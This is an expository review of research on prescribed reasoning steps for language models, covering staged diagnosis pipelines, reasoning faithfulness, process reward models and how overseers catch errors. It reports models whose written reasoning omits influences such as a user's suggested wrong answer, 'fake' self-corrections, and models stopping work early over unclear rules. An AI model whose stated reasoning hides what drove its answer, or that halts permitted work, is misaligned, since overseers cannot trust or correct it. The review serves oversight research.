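Comparing step-by-step reasoning with direct answers understates the benefit of reasoning if the model also writes out its working when it is supposed to answer directly. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this. They then told 29 open-weight models not to show any working "under any circumstances", and the models still answered at length about a third of the time.

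On a set of competition mathematics problems, the models got 17.7% right when the researchers cut them off after a few words, 38.0% when they answered at length despite a request for the answer alone, and 46.9% when asked for a chain of thought. The long "direct" answers therefore captured about 70% of the gain from reasoning that the studies were trying to measure.

Ariel and colleagues found that a simple correction often predicts how much the measured gain shrinks:

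measured gain ≈ gain over a true direct answer × (1 − w)

Here w is the share of supposedly direct answers that ran long. For the commercial model mentioned earlier, the gain over a true direct answer was 16.0 points and w was 0.79, so the formula predicts a measured gain of 3.4 points, and the actual figure was 2.7. The correction worked less well on school mathematics and failed on questions whose answers were often long names, because a long answer to those questions didn't indicate reasoning.

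Added examples can distort a comparison in the same way. Showing the models five school mathematics problems with answers but no working cut their share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples appeared to lower accuracy by 5.67 points when the models were free to answer at length, but raised it by 2.87 points when the researchers cut answers short both with and without the examples. A study that adds examples along with prescribed steps may therefore change how much the model reasons, as well as the order of its reasoning.

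Private reasoning can also hide the effect of a prescribed order. Suppose the order lowers accuracy by 10 points when a model follows it, but a reasoning model decides 80% of its answers privately before writing the first step. The measured loss would be only 2 points, which would be the right figure for a developer deciding whether to use this prompt with this model. But it could badly underestimate the harm in a pipeline where each call gives the model only part of the case.

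### Correcting one stage at a time

In a pipeline, researchers can correct one stage and measure how much the final answer improves. Cao and Chen (2026) did this in *VeriDx* with 188 difficult lung cases. In the first stage, a model read the patient's initial presentation, listed possible diagnoses and ordered tests. In the second, it received the results, updated its list and ordered more tests. In the third, it received later evidence and gave a final diagnosis.

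The researchers then replaced the model's lists and test orders with those of specialists, first in stage one only and then in stages one and two. The table shows the accuracy of the final diagnosis for four of the models, without medical images.

| Model | Model's own stages | First stage corrected | First and second stages corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
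| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Correcting the first stage raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by only 6 points, equal to about 9% of the cases it had been getting wrong. The gain was between 5 and 7 points in all 16 combinations of model and input that Cao and Chen tested. It should have been much larger if first-stage errors were the main cause of wrong diagnoses. Even with an expert's list and test results, the models usually went wrong again in a later stage. In terms of the recovery formula, new errors seem to have mattered more than the survival of old ones.

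The 6-point gain may even overstate the influence of a bad initial list. The model saw results only for tests it had ordered, so correcting the first stage also gave it better evidence. That evidence could have produced part of the gain even if the model had ignored the expert's list.

The jump to 0.88 doesn't show that the model's own second stage had ruined otherwise sound reasoning. Specialists wrote the second list after seeing the first test results, so it probably contained the correct diagnosis and only a few others, which left the model little to do but choose. The second list and test orders also determined which later findings the software showed the model, so a correct list may have led the software to show the evidence that confirmed it.

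The other scores suggest what was going wrong. On its own stages, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 0.64, so it was already naming most of the correct diagnoses. Precision is the share of the named diagnoses that are correct. Cao and Chen report recall, R, and the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, so precision follows from

precision = F1 × R ÷ (2R − F1)

For GPT-5.5, this gives roughly 0.28 on its own stages, 0.37 with the first stage corrected and 0.88 with both corrected. The model's main problem was naming too many wrong diagnoses, which is almost the opposite of premature closure. Cao and Chen also observed that models often made their lists too long and didn't narrow them when new evidence arrived. These long lists may explain why Qwen2.5-14B, a much older and smaller model, had higher accuracy than GPT-5.5 with almost the same recall. They are also another reason for the jump to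 0.88, since a specialist's short list would correct this fault.

None of these figures compares a staged procedure with an unstaged one. Cao and Chen do report that most models did well when they received the complete case at once and much worse when the information came in stages. But in the staged version a model could miss evidence by not ordering the right test, so the drop combines the effect of the stages with the effect of having less information.

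The researchers also tested a remedy in which a separate program checked each diagnosis the model proposed against a profile of the disease. The profile listed the evidence needed for the diagnosis, similar conditions and the tests that tell them apart. The program could remove a diagnosis that the evidence contradicted, add a missing one, order further tests or delay the conclusion. With all these checks, GPT-5.5's score for the final diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.71, on a different scale from the accuracy figures above. Checking only the list of diagnoses raised it to 0.64, and checking only the tests raised it to 0.63.

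One component, the closure check, stopped the model from concluding while required evidence was missing. Without it, scores fell from 0.68 to 0.50 for revising diagnoses in light of new evidence, from 0.64 to 0.46 for planning tests, and from 0.71 to 0.65 for the final diagnosis. This is some of the best evidence that a mandatory step can reduce premature closure. The effect on test planning is partly a result of the study's design, because the checks add recommended tests and the grading rewards them. The 0.06 drop in the final diagnosis score is a fairer measure of the closure check's effect.

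### Models and tasks that benefit from a procedure

In Chai and Zomorrodi's study, structured prompts helped most with choosing diagnostic tests, the task on which all three models did worst with plain prompts. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that explicit structure makes up for a missing internal strategy. Part of the pattern may also arise because a low starting score leaves more room to improve.

The largest claimed benefit comes from a commercial developer. Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, describe a five-stage workflow that their company, John Snow Labs, built around its own 7-billion-parameter medical model. The model first extracts the facts of a case into a table. The system then searches the medical literature, and the model proposes about four diagnoses, compares them using exact quotations from the table, and selects one. On 915 difficult cases,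 the model scored 60.14% with the workflow and 23.99% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.44% without the workflow.

Bayeshi and colleagues credit the 36-point gain to "workflow design alone". But the workflow also gave the model access to more than 200 million scholarly records and a library of diagnostic hints, which the models without the workflow didn't have. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the steps rather than the added knowledge, let alone whether the order of the steps mattered.

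The result still counts somewhat against the propagation claim, because DeepLens is the kind of procedure that should carry early errors forward. Later stages take facts about the patient only from the table, and software deletes any evidence whose quotation doesn't match the table. If the first stage omits a symptom, no later stage can restore it. Bayeshi and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can spread. But accuracy more than doubled, so for this small model the benefits of the whole workflow far outweighed any harm from these errors.

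Bayeshi and colleagues also claim that workflows like theirs can correct the mistakes of stronger models. They tested DeepLens on 20 cases, and it solved eight of the ten that GPT-5.2 had got wrong and all ten that GPT-5.2 had got right. If those rates held across the benchmark, DeepLens would score at least 80%, but it scored 60.14%, so the 20 cases can't have been typical. The test also shows only that the two systems make different mistakes. Bayeshi and colleagues did not run GPT-5.2 inside the workflow, but they propose doing so in future work.

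Any benefit of prescribed steps may therefore shrink as models improve. DeepLens used a small model, and Jo's template produced its clearest gain on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had failed every time without it. The evidence so far gives developers more reason to impose steps on a small model, or on a task that a model keeps failing, than on a flagship model that already does the task well.

### What model developers now advise

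OpenAI has drawn a similar distinction between stronger and weaker reasoners. Before GPT-5's release, it advised giving its o-series reasoning models "only high-level guidance" and said its GPT models often benefited from very precise instructions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI's guides for newer GPT models also recommend high-level guidance.

OpenAI recommends that prompts for GPT-5.5 describe the desired result and let the model choose how to reach it. Its example for a customer-service tool requires the model to decide eligibility from the available policy and account data, complete any permitted action before replying, and report anything that blocked the work. This is close to a coverage list because it specifies what the model must do but leaves most of the order open. OpenAI's guide reserves words such as "must" and "always" for true requirements, like safety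 rules and mandatory output fields.

Some of the same advice could make a model miss findings. The guide suggests telling the model to use the minimum evidence sufficient for a correct answer and then stop. That saves time on a simple question, but a model reviewing code might stop after the first bug. However, OpenAI's advice on searching tells the model to keep looking if the user has asked for exhaustive coverage.

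Anthropic generally prefers not to prescribe a model's reasoning steps, but for long documents it recommends having the model quote the relevant passages before doing the task. In its example, a medical assistant collects quotations from a patient's records before listing the information that would help with a diagnosis. This order puts evidence first, unlike the procedure in the shop example, which makes the model name a fault before it gathers any evidence.

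Anthropic also removed more than 80% of the standing prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to its announcement, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. It found "no measurable loss" on its coding tests, which suggests that these models no longer needed most of the instructions. Anthropic doesn't report a gain either, so the old instructions may have done little harm on those tests. It also doesn't say in the announcement how much of the deleted text prescribed steps.

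OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file may make GPT-6 Astra pause and stop work early. In the shop example, an old, forgotten rule could stop the review before the model reached the open database connection, without any anchoring or satisfaction of search. OpenAI suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the instruction whenever a skill makes it pause or leave work unfinished, so that a developer can find and remove the rule.

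## What overseers gain from written, ordered steps

Developers' advice to drop prescribed steps is mostly meant to improve answers. Someone who has to check a model's work may accept slightly worse answers in exchange for reasoning they can inspect. The argument is that a person can check the steps one by one and find errors they couldn't see from the answer alone, so a slightly less accurate procedure may be safer to rely on.

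Overseers often can't read a model's own reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, OpenAI and Google showed only summaries of their models' reasoning. For a tool built on such a model, a completed mandatory template may be the fullest account of the work that a reviewer gets.

Raw reasoning is also hard to follow. When Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the errors in an example, several complained that it was long and repetitive, and four couldn't connect premises to conclusions. The researchers attribute these difficulties to self-corrections, branches and late changes to earlier steps. A model reasoning freely also repairs its mistakes in these ways. The survey was small and didn't measure how many errors people missed, only the difficulties they had.

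### Whether the answer depends on the steps

Checking a step helps only if the model's answer depends on that step. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting a question into simpler ones makes reasoning more faithful. For example, to answer whether one band formed before another, a model would first ask when each band formed.

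Researchers gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. The model wrote an ordinary chain of thought, answered its own subquestions in one continuous text, or answered each subquestion in a separate call that didn't include the original question.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one text | Subquestions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
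| Answers changed by a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

For the second row, the researchers inserted a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite everything after it, and asked for the answer again. They count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, because it shows that the model used the step. But the same test also measures error propagation. If an answer depends on a step, checking that step is useful to a reviewer, but a mistake in the step is also more likely to make the answer wrong.

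The experiment is therefore some of the most direct evidence for the propagation claim. Imposing a question-and-answer format within one text tripled the share of final answers that a planted mistake changed. The model still chose its own subquestions, so the order wasn't fully mandated. A wrong answer to a subquestion may also be a more serious mistake than a wrong sentence in a chain of thought. Without planted mistakes, accuracy was almost the same in the two formats, perhaps because the model made fewer early errors when it answered subquestions, or because the planted mistakes spread more easily than its own.

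The last row shows results from a test for influences that the reasoning doesn't mention. The user added a remark such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong option, and the researchers never saw the model's reasoning acknowledge it. The model was more susceptible to the suggestion when it answered subquestions in one text than when it used an ordinary chain of thought. It was less susceptible when it answered them in separate calls, probably because those calls didn't include the suggestion. But they also left out useful context, and the model sometimes wrote subquestions that no one could answer without that context.

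Overseers also need to check the choice of steps. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), reviewers judged 103 of 120 decompositions written by Qwen2.5-72B to be valid. In the other 17, a model could have answered every subquestion correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

### Newer measurements of faithfulness

Decomposition has shown smaller benefits on newer models. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions designed to provoke social bias. One describes two speakers on a panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks who knew the material, although the text doesn't contain the answer. The researchers measured how much changing each detail affected the model's answer, then compared that effect with how often the model's explanation cited the detail.

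When the models answered subquestions in separate calls, the correlation between the two rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.73 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma-4-12B. The uncertainty intervals overlapped widely. Gemma got worse on a second measure, which tests whether an explanation helps predict the model's answer to an altered question.

Decomposition also didn't reduce the number of hidden influences on Qwen3.5-27B. Luo and colleagues point out that a model sees the whole question when it chooses its subquestions, so a detail it never mentions can affect that choice. They cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 by deleting every detail that the first explanation hadn't cited and asking the question again.

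Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness within the reasoning itself. For each step, they removed the earlier steps that didn't logically support it and recorded how much the model's predictions shifted (D₁). They then removed the supporting steps as well and recorded the further shift (D₂). The score is

unfaithfulness = D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

An unfaithfulness score of 0 means the model relied only on the earlier steps that justify the current one. For most of their tests, the researchers prescribed numbered steps, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. With this format, Qwen3-30B's unfaithfulness on competition mathematics averaged 3.1% for final answers and 17.7% for whole chains. In a separate test without the format, the figures were 9.2% and 27.8%.

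This suggests that the format made the written steps a better guide to the answer, but Liu and colleagues don't make that comparison. The two tests used different subsets of questions, and another model had to divide the unformatted reasoning into steps. The choice of questions can greatly affect the result. When the format was used and the same model judged which steps supported which, the average for final answers was 2.8% on one subset and 0.1% on another.

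Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between unfaithfulness and wrong answers. *RFEval* (2026) inserted reasoning that argued for a wrong answer and found almost no correlation (0.09) between a model's accuracy and how much its stated reasoning determined its answers. Overseers still have to check the reasoning for errors, though a prescribed format may make them easier to find.

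### Rewarding individual steps in training

Overseers can also check a model's steps during training. Process supervision rewards individual steps, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Since people can't label every step, developers usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to score them. In *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), each correct thought in a correct solution gets a reward and each incorrect one gets an equal penalty. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which process reward models generally did better than models that score whole solutions.

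The labels are often based on the assumption that a chain of reasoning can't recover from an error. Traditional methods use an incorrect solution only up to its first error and assume that everything after it is wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes the same assumption in its main method, though it adds an extension for models that retract steps.

Reward models can penalise solutions that correct an earlier error. Yang and colleagues tested three existing reward models on solutions that all reached the correct answer. The models accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions in which every step was right, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those containing an error that was later corrected.

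Suppose a reward model gives each step in the shop review +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. In four steps, the review summarises the file correctly, wrongly names tax rounding as the likely problem, finds the date bug, and recommends the right fix. If every step after the first error counts as wrong, the review scores −2, the same as one that keeps to the rounding theory to the end. If correct steps after an error earn credit, the review that finds the bug scores +2 and the other still scores −2. A separate reward for the right final answer would also favour the review that finds the bug.

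Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on labels that give credit to steps that correct earlier errors. When choosing among 64 solutions for each of 500 problems, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best model. However, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) warns that automatic labels can also credit a wrong step because the model later corrected it and reached the right answer.

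None of these labels shows whether the model took a step at the right time. If a developer requires the model to name a suspect before it looks at any evidence, process supervision would reward good early guesses and sound evidence about them, but it would not reward waiting. Training could therefore make the model very good at following steps in a poor order.

Some training directly rewards models for keeping the steps in order. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to restate a problem, list the facts, plan, reason, answer and assess the answer. A quarter of the reward depended on every section appearing exactly once and in order. A model that went back to add a second list of facts would have lost that part of the reward, although it could still correct itself within the reasoning section.

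Sun and colleagues also trained comparison models on plain reasoning, rewarding only correct answers. This is close to a fair test of training a model to follow a procedure, but the structured models were also rewarded for referring to earlier sections and for accurate confidence scores. When a hint turned a wrong answer into a right one, the largest structured model acknowledged the hint in 86% to 97% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 66% to 89% for its plain counterpart. Accuracy was broadly similar and differed most on the AIME 2024 competition problems.

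Corrupting the early sections sharply reduced the structured models' accuracy, so here too the steps were worth checking for errors that could spread. The models' reasoning followed their plans exactly in 90% to 97% of cases. Sun and colleagues count this as faithfulness, but a model that followed a bad plan would score just as well.

### Full templates and settled answers

A completed template can look thorough even if the model chose its answer in private reasoning beforehand. If a reasoning model had privately blamed the tax rounding in the shop file, a reviewer would see the four completed steps but not the weak reasoning behind that choice. Checking those steps could still expose a false statement, but not an alternative the model dismissed before it began the template.

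A reviewer can carefully check later reasoning steps that barely affect the model's answer. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut chains of thought short and asked for the answer, the model often gave its usual answer after seeing only a small part of the chain. The answer depended on much more of the reasoning when the model had answered subquestions in separate calls.

A step labelled "check the answer" may be especially misleading. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models' reflections after their first candidate answer mostly confirmed it and rarely changed it. *FoE* (2026) reports that 67.1% of corrections in a model's first solution were genuine and 32.4% were "fake". In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct dominated. Models therefore seem to make more of their genuine corrections before they have an answer, but a template usually puts the check last.

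### How one mistake can mislead a reviewer

An early mistake can also mislead the reviewer. A reviewer who accepts the faulty shop summary won't find the problem by checking each later step against the one before. To find it, the reviewer has to compare the summary with the code.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model was answering a question about baseball statistics. The model first recalled a figure with the words "but I'm not sure". In later steps, it restated the figure as fact, although it had found no new evidence. A reviewer who began with the later steps would have seen no sign of doubt.

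A reviewer's own mistake can spread in the same way. Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a system that splits reasoning into sentences, identifies how they depend on each other, and automatically checks their facts and logic. They tested it on 13 reasoning records with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it found 80.1% of the errors in a record, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were correct.

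ReasonDiag raised 44.48% of its false alarms because it had wrongly marked an earlier step as an error. In one record, it rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers because its web search had found a similar but different claim. It then flagged 18 steps in a row. A person who saw 18 warnings might reasonably conclude that the reasoning was hopeless, even though they all came from one mistake by the checker.

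Without the spread flags, roughly 44% of the remaining flags would have been right. Showing which flags depend on which can help a reviewer trace a burst of flags to its source. The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but they had no other tool to compare it with, and the study didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

Separate steps limit the spread of errors only if they don't depend on one another. A reviewer who misjudges one item on a coverage list can still judge the next one correctly. But in a mandated sequence where each step builds on the last, a wrong verdict on the second step can affect every later verdict.

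### When more errors leave fewer uncaught

The safety of a procedure depends on how many errors remain after review:

uncaught errors = errors made × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 reports from each of two versions of the shop tool. When the model reasons freely, 100 reports are faulty and the overseer catches 40% of them, so 60 go undetected. When the model must follow mandated steps, 130 are faulty but the overseer catches 60%, so 52 go undetected. The mandated version is therefore safer to rely on, even though it is less accurate.

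For the mandated version to come out ahead, the overseer must catch more than

1 − (errors without mandate ÷ errors with mandate) × (1 − share caught without mandate)

Here that is 1 − (100 ÷ 130) × 0.6, or about 54%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found error rates in the same ratio, 14.0% for a chain of thought and 18.2% for separate calls, so an overseer who catches 40% of errors in ordinary reasoning would also need to catch 54% with separate calls. Answering subquestions in one text reduced accuracy so little that catching 42% would be enough. None of these studies measured how many errors people catch with and without a mandated order, so it is unknown whether real reviewers would reach these thresholds. False alarms would make them harder to reach, and ReasonDiag raised more than two for every real error it found.

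The type of error matters as well. A reviewer can compare a false statement with the code, but nothing in the report points to a bug that the model never mentioned. Suppose the 100 faulty reports from free-form reasoning consist of 60 with a false claim and 40 with a missed bug, and the overseer catches 60% of the false claims but only 10% of the missed bugs. That again leaves 60 uncaught. Now suppose mandated steps raise the catch rate for false claims to 90% and do nothing for missed bugs. The result depends on which errors the mandate adds:

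| Version | False claims made | Missed bugs | Uncaught after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Mandate that adds false claims | 90 | 40 | 45 |
| Mandate that adds mostly missed bugs | 70 | 60 | 61 |

Both mandated versions produce 130 faulty reports. Careful review can reduce that number below what it would be with no mandate if the mandate mainly carries early errors into the conclusion. But if the mandate mainly makes the model miss findings, slightly more faulty reports remain than with no mandate, even when the reviewer catches nine in ten false claims.

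## Procedures that allow return and repeated search, and how to test them

An overseer can't check a bug that the model never mentions, so a procedure has to catch missed findings before the report reaches anyone. Developers can do this while keeping written steps by adding chances to look again or letting the model change an earlier answer.

| Change to the procedure | Failure it targets | In the shop review |
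|---|---|---|
| Open look before the list | Missing what the list doesn't name | Read the file and note anything odd before the first step |
| Coverage list in any order | Premature closure | Answer separately for dates, connections and error handling |
| Later "most likely" answer | Anchoring | List every suspicious line before naming a main fault |
| Required return | Error propagation | Correct the summary if the code contradicts it |
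| Second search | Satisfaction of search | After finding the date bug, search for other faults |
| Pooled independent passes | Chance misses | Run several fresh reviews and combine their findings |

### Looking first and judging later

In several of the more successful checklist trials, people made their own diagnosis before using the list, which is some reason to put an open reading before fixed checks. An open reading can also find faults that fixed checks miss. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a system in which ordinary software runs fixed checks and a language model reads the same work. In one test, the software checked whether every number in a scientific report matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results files or logs, but none of the 25 whose wrong result was the same in the report, results files and logs. The model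 flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason. On data with planted faults, the software flagged 92 of 140 faulty items and the model flagged 65, but together they flagged 112.

Dong didn't test whether the open look or the list should come first. Starting with the open look may be better because a list can narrow what a reader expects to find. A request to mark nodules apparently had this effect on radiologists who missed a large breast mass.

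A coverage list probably works best when each item needs its own answer, since people in the visual search experiment missed fewer targets when they had to confirm every one. Leaving the order open lets a model follow a lead through the code and return to the remaining items later. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often reject correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. So a short list suited to the type of file, followed by "what else is wrong?", seems better than a list of everything that could go wrong.

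A model can also lose findings when it moves from a list to a conclusion. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to list every shape in a crowded picture and state how many of each type there were. For one picture, GPT-6.1 correctly listed all 173 shapes but stated counts that added up to 188. It wrote a perfect list for 20 of 50 pictures, but its stated counts were wrong for 19 of those 20. Asking for the list first and having software count the shapes in it reduced the counting error by 85% for GPT-6.1 and 99% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

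Counting shapes doesn't involve weighing evidence, so this result doesn't show that delaying a judgement prevents anchoring. But it suggests a simple safeguard for the shop review. The model could list every suspicious line before choosing the main fault, and software could copy the whole list into the report. The open connection would then reach the developer even if the model's conclusion mentioned only the date bug.

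### Returning to an earlier step

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* outlines a way to treat reasoning as a graph in which a model can add, change or delete steps. A developer could turn this into a rule requiring the model to correct any earlier step that new evidence contradicts and redo whatever depends on it. The closure check in VeriDx is narrower because it holds back the conclusion only while required evidence is missing.

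*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some evidence that changing answers during reasoning helps. Latent reasoning models work through a problem in internal numerical states instead of written text, and researchers can track which answer a model favours at each step. In 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model first settled on one answer and later switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher on these questions than on the rest. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option whose wording most resembled the question.

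The paper concludes that the models are more accurate because they revise, but the questions on which they revised may have differed in other ways. Only 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer. The models also chose when to switch, whereas a mandatory procedure would have to specify when.

What the model returns to may matter as much as whether it returns. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared reviews in the session that produced the work with reviews in a new session. A single review in the original session found 28.3% of the errors, and 26.2% of its findings were correct. When the model reviewed the work a second time, these figures fell to 22.7% and 21.0%. A review in a new session found 27.1% of the errors, and 31.5% of its findings were correct. This fits the earlier result that small models shown their own failed program tended to write nearly the same program again. A required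 return should therefore send the model to the code, not just to its previous answer.

### Searching again and pooling the results

Code review tools seem to need a second search. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) from popular Python projects. The table shows results for a tool running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is recall multiplied by the number of issues.

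| Issues in the pull request | Pull requests | Recall | Issues found per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 | 38% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 139 | 24% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 56 | 16% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 17 | 12% | 0.47 |
| 5 or more | 22 | 9% | At least 0.44 |

The tool found an average of about half an issue per pull request, whether the pull request contained two issues or five. This looks more like satisfaction of search than the results for Llama-3.3-70B, which found more flaws when there were more to find. However, pull requests with many issues may also be larger or have subtler problems, and Zeng and colleagues didn't compare versions of the same code with different numbers of issues.

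They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash review each pull request ten times and combine the reviews in a final call. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. Precision, calculated from recall and the F1 score, stayed at about 17%, so the numbers of correct and incorrect findings both roughly doubled. The ten reviews can run in parallel in about 39 seconds, and combining them took another 24. The gains became small after five reviews, while the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of reviews. Five reviews by Flash scored slightly higher than one by Gemini 2.5 Pro, for less than two thirds of the price.

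Dong found a similar pattern with newer models. The test used 110 short programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones, along with 150 correct programs. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings. If every reading had the same independent chance of flagging each program, eight readings would have flagged

1 − (1 − 0.107)^8 = 60%

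The readings reached only half that level because they tended to miss the same programs. Rereading can't fix some of these misses. Models from three families never flagged 57 of the faulty programs, and two model raters judged that for 44 of those, the specification didn't determine the correct behaviour. Rereading also helps only if the readings vary somewhat. When Dong ran one model at the setting that minimises randomness, its verdict changed on only three of the 110 programs.

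Using a different model can help more than calling the same one again. In tests by Shi and colleagues, models had to click on a described item in a screenshot. A second call to GPT-6.1 found 18% of the targets the first call missed, and a third found only 7.5% of those still missing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 29% of the targets GPT-6.1 missed, and Gemini 3.8 found 37%.

Better instructions can also provide some of the benefit of repeated passes. Dong added one sentence telling the model to find what the visible tests didn't cover. In a single reading, the model then flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs, up from 10. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, although that increase could be due to chance.

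### What the extra findings cost

Every extra reading is another chance to raise a false alarm. In Dong's tests, eight readings flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Twenty readings across three model families flagged 48.2% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 similar programs, 100 of them faulty. Eight readings would catch 30 faulty programs and wrongly flag 144 correct ones. Twenty would catch 48 and wrongly flag 324, which is ten more false alarms for each additional fault caught.

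A developer could keep only the findings that two passes agree on, but results differ on how well this removes false alarms. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, ran each scan five times. All five runs included 85% of the known vulnerabilities that the models found at least once, but only 14% of the other reports. Snyk's own scanner supplied the list of known vulnerabilities, so some of those other reports may have been real. A second review in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reversed only 28 of 167 rejections of correct programs. Both results could hold if a model keeps rejecting the same program but gives a different reason each time.

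Shi and colleagues derive a rule for deciding whether to drop unconfirmed findings. Dropping them reduces the total cost of errors if

share that are real < cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a bug is as bad as checking a false alarm, the developer should drop unconfirmed findings when fewer than half are real. If missing a bug is nine times as bad, the developer should drop them only when fewer than one in ten are real. Developers can estimate this share by checking a sample. In the shop file, an open connection can eventually stop the server, so it would probably be worth keeping many findings that only one pass reported.

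### A second complete examination in trauma care

Trauma teams combine a strict order with a later search of the whole body. When a badly injured patient arrives, the team checks the airway first, then breathing, circulation, neurological state and the rest of the body. *Tertiary Survey bei Traumapatienten* (Beck, Spieckermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of German expert recommendations, describes the principle as "treat first what kills first". A head-to-toe examination follows unless the patient needs immediate surgery. This order is sensible because a blocked airway can kill within minutes, but the early examinations miss some injuries. The recommendations cite a German registry study in which 9.2% of patients had significant injuries that doctors found only after the patients had reached intensive care.

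The tertiary survey is a complete, unhurried repeat examination and a review of all scans and test results. Beck and colleagues recommend doing it 6 to 12 hours after the accident and repeating it once the patient is awake enough to describe pain or numbness. Doctors compare the results with earlier findings and confirm or change the treatment plan, so the survey requires them to return to earlier conclusions as well as search again. The experts acknowledge no clear evidence exists on the best timing or sequence.

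*The effect of tertiary surveys on missed injuries in trauma* (Keijzers, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2012) reviewed ten studies, none of them randomised. Overall, tertiary surveys found injuries that earlier examinations had missed in 4.3% of patients. Rates in individual studies ranged from 1.3% to 65%. In the study with the highest rate, a trauma specialist who knew the study's purpose did every survey. After one hospital introduced the survey, the share of its patients with injuries discovered even later fell from 2.4% to 1.5%.

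A useful survey can look harmful if the injuries it finds are counted as missed. In the before-and-after comparisons, the share of patients with injuries missed at first and found by the survey rose from about 3% to 7%, because doctors were finding more of them. A developer who adds a second search to a code review could likewise count the bugs it finds as new failures. A useful second search should reduce the number of injuries or bugs still undetected at the end.

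Later evidence is less encouraging. In *A Prospective Evaluation of Missed Injuries in Trauma Patients*, Keijzers, Campbell and colleagues (2013) studied 487 patients treated before or after an Australian hospital made the survey a formal requirement. Injuries missed at first but found in hospital affected 3.8% of patients before the change and 4.8% after it. Among patients reached by phone a month after discharge, the hospital had missed injuries in 13.7% of those treated before the change and 11.5% of those treated after it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

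That study couldn't have detected even a large benefit, because the requirement raised the share of patients who received a survey only from 27% to 42%. If a survey halved a patient's chance of leaving hospital with an undetected injury, the extra surveys would have reduced the rate from 13.7% to only about 12.5%, a difference far too small to detect in roughly 250 patients.

The benefit may also be small where injuries are mild and scans are good. *Tertiary Survey in the Days of Modern Imaging* reports that surveys of 507 patients found six significant new injuries, three of them broken teeth. More than half of the patients had no significant injuries.

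*What is the effect of a formalised trauma tertiary survey procedure* (Keijzers, Del Mar and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned randomised trial of 6,380 patients in about 16 hospitals that could have settled the matter. The trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *The effect of a formalised trauma tertiary survey procedure on missed injury* (2013), lists it as withdrawn for lack of funding, staff or facilities. Keijzers and colleagues warned that surveys take staff time and can lead to unnecessary tests and diagnoses of injuries that would heal on their own. They also noted that the same team may miss the same injury twice. Similarly, repeated readings by one model tend to miss the same bugs.

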